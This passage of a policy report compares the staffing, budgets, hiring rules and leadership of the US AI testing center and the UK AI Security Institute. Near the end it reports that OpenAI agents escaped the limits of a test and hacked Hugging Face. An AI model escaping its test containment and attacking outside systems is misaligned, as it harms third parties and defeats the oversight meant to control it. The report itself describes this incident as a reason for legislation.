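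Across a broader set of agencies, far more people resigned than were dismissed. GAO studied 11 agencies with health or safety missions and found that 19 percent of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. Resignations, retirements and a deferred resignation program made up 78.6 percent of the probationary departures, while dismissals and layoffs made up 17.8 percent.

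At the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, 28 percent of probationary employees left, compared with 21 percent of all staff. The number on probation fell from 8,010 to 4,692 over the year, partly because few people joined and others completed their probation. These figures include some long-serving employees on probation after a promotion to manager, so they only approximate what happened to new recruits.

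Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026) reports that the federal government also lost 19,519 computing, data and telecommunications staff between January 20 and December 31, 2025. About 450 of the departures were formal layoffs. New hires replaced only about 2,300 of the people who left.

The administration has cited the small share of layoffs across the government as evidence that most people left by choice. Many former employees disagree, saying they resigned because their workplaces were hostile or managers threatened them with layoffs. The email that first offered deferred resignation warned staff that the government could not fully assure them of their jobs. Resignations under those conditions reflect job insecurity more than salary, which had hardly changed.

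### Tech Force

In December 2025, after a year of departures, the administration launched Tech Force to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms. OPM tests and screens applicants, then shares lists of candidates with agencies. OPM director Scott Kupor had hoped to have the first cohort in place as early as the end of March 2026.

OPM did not release the first candidate lists until that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The program had reached half its goal in 11 months.

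Officials mostly blamed the hiring process. Kupor said that agency personnel offices were not used to hiring from central lists and were confused about whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding was lengthy. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud software, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave afterward.

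The program's design may have contributed to the delay. LawAI's *US Tech Force* points out that the General Services Administration formally employed the Digital Corps fellows and lent them to other agencies. Under Tech Force, each agency must do its own hiring, so a candidate who has passed OPM's tests still has to go through that agency's personnel office.

Digital Corps fellowships were also meant to lead to permanent jobs, but the program has not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office. Tech Force does not necessarily expect its recruits to stay. A House bill would offer them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Without such a route, the first recruits will start to leave in 2028.

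### Is pay the main constraint?

The most relevant audit is GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025), which covers the five civilian departments with the most cybersecurity employees, including Commerce. Officials at all five departments cited the pay gap with private employers. Officials at four departments cited slow recruitment processing, and officials at four cited limited budgets. Commerce officials cited slow processing but not limited budgets.

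Pay was the most common complaint, but complaints don't measure how many candidates each department lost because of it. The departments had tried special salary rates, cash awards, student loan repayment and faster processing, but none had measured whether these worked. GAO made 23 recommendations, some of them to fix this lack of measurement. By March 2026 the departments had carried out one, according to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026).

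The two recruitment drives offer better evidence because they show where candidates got stuck. Tech Force received 6,000 applications within about two months. In a June 2 memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs were available to hire. Only about 60 Tech Force recruits were at work that month. Higher salaries would not have made personnel offices process the other candidates any faster.

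Hiring can also fail in jobs for which AI companies do not compete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the tax agency's inspector general found it had hired 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to bring in to process returns for the 2026 filing season. The freeze may have caused the shortfall, or it may reflect the agency's own priorities, since its chief executive said he was satisfied with the number of staff.

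Most of this evidence, though, concerns junior or general staff. A salary of $150,000 may attract a recent graduate, but a senior researcher who could lead an AI company's safety testing would probably lose most of their income by accepting it. Thousands of applications from junior candidates don't show that an agency could hire senior researchers. An AI testing body needs both, and the quality of its tests depends on a few senior people. Pay and the rules on shares are probably the main obstacles to filling those senior posts. For the larger number of engineers who build and run the tests, slow hiring looks like the bigger obstacle.

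It is harder to judge how much the events of 2025 have hurt recruitment. When asked whether news of layoffs had weakened the government's pitch, Kupor said "unequivocally no", and the 6,000 applications give him some support. Quirarte expected hiring to become "really hard" after the dismissals. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that by November 2026 the government's recruiters faced waning interest among young workers.

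The 500 Tech Force recruits replaced about 3 percent of the government's net loss of technology staff in 2025. Even ordinary-looking losses matter to a small center. If it hired 50 specialists and lost them at the rate Commerce lost probationary employees in 2025, it would have 36 after 12 months. To get back to 50, it would need 14 new hires, each taking an average of 101 days to hire.

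## The US center for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

The US center began in late 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, but no law required them to. Its first appropriation, for fiscal 2024, was $10 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received the same amount in each of the next two years. In that time its name, purpose and tasks all changed.

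A government-wide hiring freeze began in January 2025, and within weeks the government began dismissing probationary employees. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI and shifted its attention toward national security risks and foreign AI. ABC News reported that the center has lost staff, but no count of its 2025 departures is public.

The center was more vulnerable than most offices. It was little more than a year old when the freeze began, so most of its hires from outside government were probably still on probation. Across the Commerce Department, 28 percent of probationary employees left during 2025. The freeze exempted national security jobs, but it is unclear whether the center's posts qualified.

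### The tasks added in July 2025

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan gave the center a long list of work. Its recommendations tell agencies what they should do and do not bind them, and a plan cannot appropriate money. IFP combined the plan's tasks with those in Lutnick's June announcement and sorted them into four groups:

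- Bring leading AI researchers into government, work with outside projects on understanding and controlling AI models, and run hackathons.
- Build tests for dangers such as help with bioweapons or hidden backdoors in foreign models, and write standards for matters such as secure government data centers.
- Keep testing new models, American and foreign, study how other countries use AI, and help set up a clearing house where banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks.
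- Pass the findings to government and industry, and represent the United States in international standards bodies.

The center has done some of this. It published assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and has described significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Other tasks, such as the clearing house, need several agencies to cooperate and a team to manage that cooperation.

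### How many people work there

No headcount for the center is public for the end of its first, second or third year. The closest available figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had more than three times the center's staff. The article does not specify whether the comparison covers all staff or only technical staff, or how it counts people on loan.

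As a rough check, a budget of $15 million a year would support about 33 people, and $10 million about 22, assuming IFP's $350,000 per technical employee plus about 30 percent for other overhead, contracts and computing. The center could have more staff if other agencies were paying for people they had lent it.

Transformer reports that many people regard this small group as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. So the center has recruited at least some senior researchers despite federal pay limits, but it has not had the money to hire a large team to work with them.

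### What the center has had to spend

The center's money has come from its share of NIST's appropriation and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half in each.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
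| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | Up to about $15 million |
| 2027, October 1 to December 11 | About $2 million | None scheduled | About $2 million |
| 2027, White House request | $27 million | None scheduled | $27 million |

Published comparisons with the UK differ because they treat the loan differently. ABC News counted only the appropriation and put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer included half the loan and put it at just over one-sixth.

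Accounts of the 2026 budget also give a much larger figure, $55 million. President Trump signed that year's spending law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the law's explanatory statement, which directs at least $55 million to NIST's "ongoing AI research and measurement science efforts." That covers AI work across all of NIST, including the Information Technology Laboratory's own projects. The statement allows up to $10 million, apparently part of the $55 million, for work done through the center.

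The same law limited how much money NIST's leaders could move to the center from other programs in the research account. They could not cut any program listed in the statement without prior approval from the appropriations committees, but they could still take money from unlisted work.

### The 2027 budget

The White House's $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The expansion would pay for rapid testing of the most advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The $27 million is part of a $173 million request for NIST's measurement and standards work on critical and emerging technologies. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking abilities than their predecessors.

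Congress has not enacted a 2027 budget for the center. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats puts NIST's research money at $725 million, excluding projects that members of Congress picked. That would be $119 million, or about 14 percent, less than in 2026. Any extra money for the center would then have to come from laboratories that were already shrinking.

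McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate committee did not publish its draft until November 12. The draft is more generous to science in general, with modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs, where the House committee backed cuts of 20 and 17 percent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion for the whole bill, up from about $78 billion in 2026, but the 2030 census will take a substantial share of the increase.

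The House and Senate still have to agree on one text. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the funding levels and the language protecting science agencies from cuts remain unsettled, and the current stopgap law is due to expire on December 11.

The center probably has less money than it did last year. The stopgap law continues the center's appropriation at the 2026 rate, but the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless the center saved some of the loan or NIST makes up the difference, its annual funding has fallen from about $15 million to $10 million. During the same months, the administration was asking Congress to nearly triple the appropriation.

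### What the job would cost

To estimate what the center's tasks would cost, IFP interviewed members of leading AI evaluation organizations and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies, including the UK institute. It then priced two versions of the center.

The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would write baseline standards and meet with industry twice a year. It could not run hackathons, help companies protect their models from theft or do much to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI. The equipped version, at $84 million, could do every task on the list.

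IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee is a $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover NIST's other internal costs, a ratio it took from NIST's budget papers. Dividing each group's cost by $350,000 shows how many technical staff the equipped version would have:

| Group of tasks | Annual cost | Technical staff implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bring expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
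| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 150 |

IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10 percent for other overhead. Contracts and grants add another 10 percent of the resulting sum, and computing adds 8 percent. The total is $74 million to $79 million, a little short of $84 million, and IFP's written explanation does not account for the difference. By the same ratios, a limited center would have nearly 60 people, still about twice as many as the center could afford in 2026.

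The computing assumption looks weakest. Eight percent comes to a little over $5 million a year for the equipped center and less than $2 million for the limited one. IFP ties this sum to the payroll, but the actual cost depends on how many models the center tests, how long each test runs and how many times testers repeat it. AI agents now work on tasks for hours, and the UK institute has found that allowing them more computing can change the capability a test measures. If the equipped center needed five times as much computing as IFP assumes, its budget would exceed $100 million.

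IFP expects test suites to last for many years, which is doubtful, and this expectation affects the largest item in its budget. If the 70 people who develop tests and standards have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy, instead of moving on to running tests, the center will need more people than IFP budgeted for or will run fewer tests.

The pay assumption is crude but matters less to the total. IFP applies one salary to everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If the center paid 20 senior researchers $253,100, the usual maximum for federal critical pay, the total would rise by only about $2 million, even with IFP's multiplier. The more serious problem is that such people might not take the job at that salary.

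IFP's estimate may be too high. It adds 10 percent for overhead to a salary figure that already includes a large allowance for overhead, so it may count some costs twice. In June 2026 an executive order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. If those agencies do much of the testing themselves, the center will need fewer cyber specialists.

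IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on the center if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as the UK does. That figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model takes about as many engineers in the US as in the UK, whatever the size of the government.

Given these weaknesses, $84 million is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate but a poor basis for a budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, similarly estimates about $100 million a year, but concedes that nobody yet knows the exact amount. It is much clearer that $10 million is too little, because it would pay for less than half of IFP's limited version.

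### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director since then.

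The center kept testing models, but its work had little visible effect on the government's main decisions about AI. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. The outcome depended much more on a contest among officials and business leaders with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

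The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about these models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is weak evidence of how good the center's testers are, since they may have reported their findings privately. But outsiders can see much more of the UK institute's contribution from these documents.

Less of the center's work has been public since the spring. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its reports on leading models. The June executive order also lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the new classified assessments with AI developers and researchers.

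Members of Congress objected. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible and to have it work alongside the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, other members began asking why the reports had stopped.

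There is good reason to keep a report secret when it would show attackers what a model can do for them. But a blanket halt on publishing also hides work that poses no such risk, and it makes the center's methods harder for outside researchers to check. It may also hurt recruitment, since researchers build their reputations by publishing. Partners outside government can still release some results. FedScoop reported that the chemistry-risk test Scale AI published in October was the first to come out of the company's partnership with the center.

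### Closer to the White House

The White House had been taking a larger role in running the center since the spring. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center in about April. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials, whose names are not public, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

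By then the center had been renamed a second time, to CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center is still legally part of the Commerce Department.

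Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. The halt in publishing gives the critics some support, because it shows the administration was already willing to control what the center makes public. An official who works in the White House would also find it harder to report a test result that contradicted a decision the president had announced.

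Supporters of the move expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The events of the spring partly support this, because the center had tested the model at issue but people elsewhere decided what to do about it. Officials who work near those people could get test results to them before they decide.

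The center could both gain influence inside the government and lose independence, so evidence for one view does not refute the other. There is less reason to expect more money. The White House requested $27 million in April, well before the planned move, and Congress has not yet provided it. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", especially to recruit experts for limited tours of duty. His support may help with the fiscal 2028 request, which the White House is now preparing.

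Moving three senior people also has an immediate drawback. If the center has between 20 and 35 staff, as its budget suggests, they make up roughly a tenth of it. They may keep directing tests from their new offices. But if coordinating policy takes up their time, the center will have lost some of its most experienced people even though none of them resigned.

### Bills to write the center into law

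Because the center exists by executive decision, a president or commerce secretary can rename it, change its purpose or close it without asking Congress. Several bills would give it a legal basis, but none has become law.

| Bill | Money for the center | Hiring of technical experts | Permanence | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Capped; sponsor wants to remove the cap | Creates the center in law | Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
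| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | No sum named | NIST's limit rises from 15 to 30, through 2035 | Creates the center in law with no end date | Introduced and sent to committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act (House) | $10 million for 2027 only | NIST's authority lasts two more years | Ends after six years | Introduced and sent to committee |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | $100 million | No change reported | Moves the center out of NIST but keeps it in Commerce | Not yet introduced in July 2026 |

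Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, supported a higher figure.

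Transformer's sources say a House rule prevents such bills from authorizing more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The bill therefore authorizes less than the $27 million the White House has requested. Even if it passed, appropriators could keep providing $10 million.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would raise the maximum number of critical technical experts NIST can appoint under a special authority from 15 to 30. These positions are for NIST as a whole, so the center would have to compete with other laboratories for them. The bill also lists 17 functions for the center, from testing models to identifying jobs that need AI training, but specifies no funding for them. If it passed without new appropriations, it would worsen the staff shortage.

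The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, offers the weakest guarantee. It would require NIST to set up the center only if appropriations were available. It would authorize one year of funding at the center's current level, and the section on the center would expire after six years.

Neither Young and Cantwell's bill nor Lieu's would let the center compel a company to hand over a model. Lieu's would also bar federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company based on what it tells the center. These limits may make companies more willing to cooperate, but they would leave the center dependent on companies' goodwill.

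A legal basis would protect the center from abolition by a hostile administration, and Transformer suggests that the added stability could help it attract staff. It would have offered less protection against the events of 2026, because the two bills' provisions on the center would not require it to publish its results for particular models, and a president could still remove its director. Lieu's bill does include a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity, which might discourage officials from altering findings. The Senate bill would allow only the center and the company concerned to see that company's confidential material. That could complicate the present arrangement if officials who had moved to the White House no longer counted as part of the center.

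The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the center license independent organizations to audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer judged in July that Democratic opposition to this provision had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

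Some lawmakers want to move the center. Obernolte's committee-approved bill calls for a study of whether it should leave NIST, either for another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Others have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War. They worry that Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning that an American product is dangerous. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and national security laboratories, but a move would interrupt the center's work and could lead more staff to leave.

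Another bill, the EPIC Act, would help the center without changing its legal status. It would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in this one. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and industry partnerships that are hard to run on annual appropriations, but accepts that the center's core work would still need public money. The foundation would need strict rules about donors, since the companies with the most reason to support AI testing include those whose models the center tests.

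The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the Science Committee would have to repeat its vote.

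## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute either, but it grew much faster than the US center. In August 2025, less than two years after its launch, it had about 250 employees, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate, a division of a government department with no separate legal existence. British ministers can create one without an act of Parliament. Its staff are civil servants and its funding comes from the department's budget, so to set it up in 2023 the prime minister needed only a willing department and available funds. Ministers could close or merge the institute just as easily.

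### Staff since 2024

| Date | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not public | Over 30 |
| August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 |
| June 2026 | About 200 | Over 100 |

The June 2026 figures come from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement for its next director. If both totals are right, the number of non-technical staff fell from about 160 to no more than 100 in ten months, but it is at least as likely that staff were counted differently for the two totals.

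The institute's technical staff roughly tripled between 2024 and August 2025 but has grown slowly since. In November 2026, its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles. The institute seems to have stopped expanding at about the size its budget supports.

People close to the institute give several reasons for its early growth. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like "great startups within government." Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, said its staff may be able to concentrate on advanced models because they have no regulations to enforce. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join the institute and became its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government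 had declined over time. He thinks early results persuaded officials to give the institute more freedom.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

The institute had funding from the start. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, received £100 million in 2023, more than twice the EU AI Office's initial funding. This was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so it isn't directly comparable with later figures.

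The institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million. In October 2025 its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published spending plans that allotted it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025).

That is a 9 percent cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the budget for 2029/30 will buy about 16 percent less than the budget for 2025/26 did. Of the nine organizations and programs with their own lines in the plan, only the institute has the same budget in all four years. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the same period.

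These figures come from a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. Parliament must still approve each year's spending, but the annual requests usually follow the plan, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect to win the vote. For 2026/27, DSIT asked for £15.2 billion in capital spending, the category that includes research. This was 0.3 percent less than the Spending Review had planned.

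A multi-year settlement gives managers a good idea of their future budgets, so they can offer a researcher a three-year contract or sign a long agreement for computing power. Those commitments would be risky on a yearly budget. DSIT also said it would move some money between years when a project was unavoidably delayed, so a team that hires late may be able to keep the money it didn't spend. The US center, by contrast, began fiscal 2027 on stopgap funding.

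The settlement could still change. DSIT described its figures as a guide and reserved the right to take money from programs that underspend or underperform. The government then abolished DSIT in the summer of 2026, so the officials who now control the budget may have different priorities.

### Hiring without open competition

Civil service jobs in the UK normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule, but a 2010 law allows it to make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them.

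AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024. The researchers it wanted were used to starting a new job within a week of applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary skills.

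The commission responded with what it calls class approvals. A class approval exempts a defined group of posts from open competition, so the institute can fill any post in that group without running a full competition for it. The commission attached several conditions:

- The post has to be of the agreed type.
- Candidates have to go through technical and behavioral interviews.
- The institute has to report on its use of the exceptions, which the commission monitors.
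- The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, from Pay Band 2 upward.

The first approvals covered only a few people. As the institute's reporting improved, the commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use, and it has since extended the method to other organizations. Candidates still have to show they are good enough, but the institute does not have to give everyone a chance to apply. This saves time but risks favoring people its staff already know.

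The commission did not publish the number of people hired this way or the average time it took. The one-week figure is what candidates expect, and the institute probably takes longer. Applicants for its technical roles submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews. They also need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before they can start.

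Technical posts are open to people of almost any nationality, and the institute sponsors their visas. Policy and operations staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status under the EU scheme. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, so it chooses from a much smaller pool.

Security vetting limits the benefit of this openness. The two intermediate levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs these clearances, but an engineer who arrives from California may have to wait two years before working on tests that use secret information about weapons.

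### How £74,605 becomes £145,000

The institute tops up civil service salaries with a technical allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement that was online in August 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
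| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary is roughly what an ordinary civil servant of the same grade would earn. At level 7, the allowance adds £70,395, almost doubling that salary. The employee receives both parts as normal pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. The contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

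The institute's pay for senior researchers is generous by civil service standards but low by those of AI companies. They can earn more than the director, whose job helping to lead some 200 people was advertised at £100,000 to £162,500. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily get seven-figure packages.

At the exchange rate Transformer used, £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the ceiling on the US General Schedule. Higher top salaries therefore cannot explain why the British institute has so many more people than the US center. The institute's larger budget, faster hiring and openness to foreigners are better explanations. It also offers things many researchers want, including access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish.

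Technical pay is a fairly small part of the budget. If 100 technical employees all earned the top rate, their salaries and pensions would cost about £17 million a year before payroll taxes, or 28 percent of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, offices, computing and outside research. A frozen budget may therefore limit the amount of testing before it limits the number of testers, particularly if new AI agents need longer and more expensive tests.

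### Fixed terms and departures

The commission describes its exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period." Fixed terms may suit researchers who don't want a civil service career, but they also mean the institute must keep replacing staff. If 100 technical staff stayed for an average of three years, the institute would have to hire about 33 people a year to keep its numbers level.

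No turnover rate is public, but several senior people have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, resigned from the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit in the San Francisco area. Researchers from the institute's alignment team are joining him there. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy with the institute's executives for two years, became the first CEO of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October, according to the foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

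None of these people left for a leading AI company. That is weak evidence that such companies aren't hiring away the institute's staff, because junior engineers can change jobs without anyone reporting it. The institute also gained at least two employees from the EU AI Office in 2025 and lost one researcher to it.

### A year of interim leadership

The institute spent almost a year without a permanent director. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, a role in which he still oversaw the institute, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had also begun advising the prime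 minister and could no longer give the institute all her time.

DSIT advertised for a permanent director in June 2026. By August the institute had chosen Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set it up, and Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September Leung became vice-chair and took on another advisory role, with the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

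It is less clear who leads the research. The job advertisement described a chief research officer who would run the institute jointly with the director, at equal rank. But Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, have both given up their posts. In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors. Neither has a background in AI research. Irving had publicly invited experienced research directors to apply for his job, so the institute knew it had a gap to fill.

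The change of leadership also coincided with a dispute with Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

### Dependence on ministers

Because the institute is part of a department, ministers can redefine its job with an announcement. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records a minister explaining that the team worked on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that free speech and bias were matters for others. The minister said the team had always worked this way, and there is no sign that the change led to the kind of upheaval the US center went through that year.

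So far the institute has had support from both main parties. It began under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and most of its growth came under his Labour successor, Keir Starmer. Its new director, De Zoete, had worked for Conservative ministers and for the campaign to leave the European Union, but the Labour government hired him as an adviser in March 2026, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). Andy Burnham's government then kept the institute when it abolished DSIT.

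This support has probably mattered more than a statute would have. But it depends on each new government choosing to continue it, and no government has yet wanted to close the institute.

### Voluntary access to models

The institute's dependence on companies' consent caused trouble early on. In 2024, a parliamentary committee found that some developers had not given it access for pre-release tests, despite an agreement at the summit where the institute was launched (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

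Access has improved since then. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had secured agreements with the major developers and tested more than 30 advanced models. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the institute, had already given Parliament a total of over 30 in October 2025, so the later figure does little to show how much testing the institute did in the following months.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that its access has come under threat. That access may not depend on companies alone. When the British government announced in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, it said this followed work with developers and the US government. If Washington restricts what American companies may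 share, the institute could lose access even when the companies are willing to provide it.

### Proposals for legislation in 2026

Pressure for a law grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration."

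He went a little further in October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers would consider changes through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Their main example was a system for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reports could give the institute more information but would not give it a legal basis or a right to test models.

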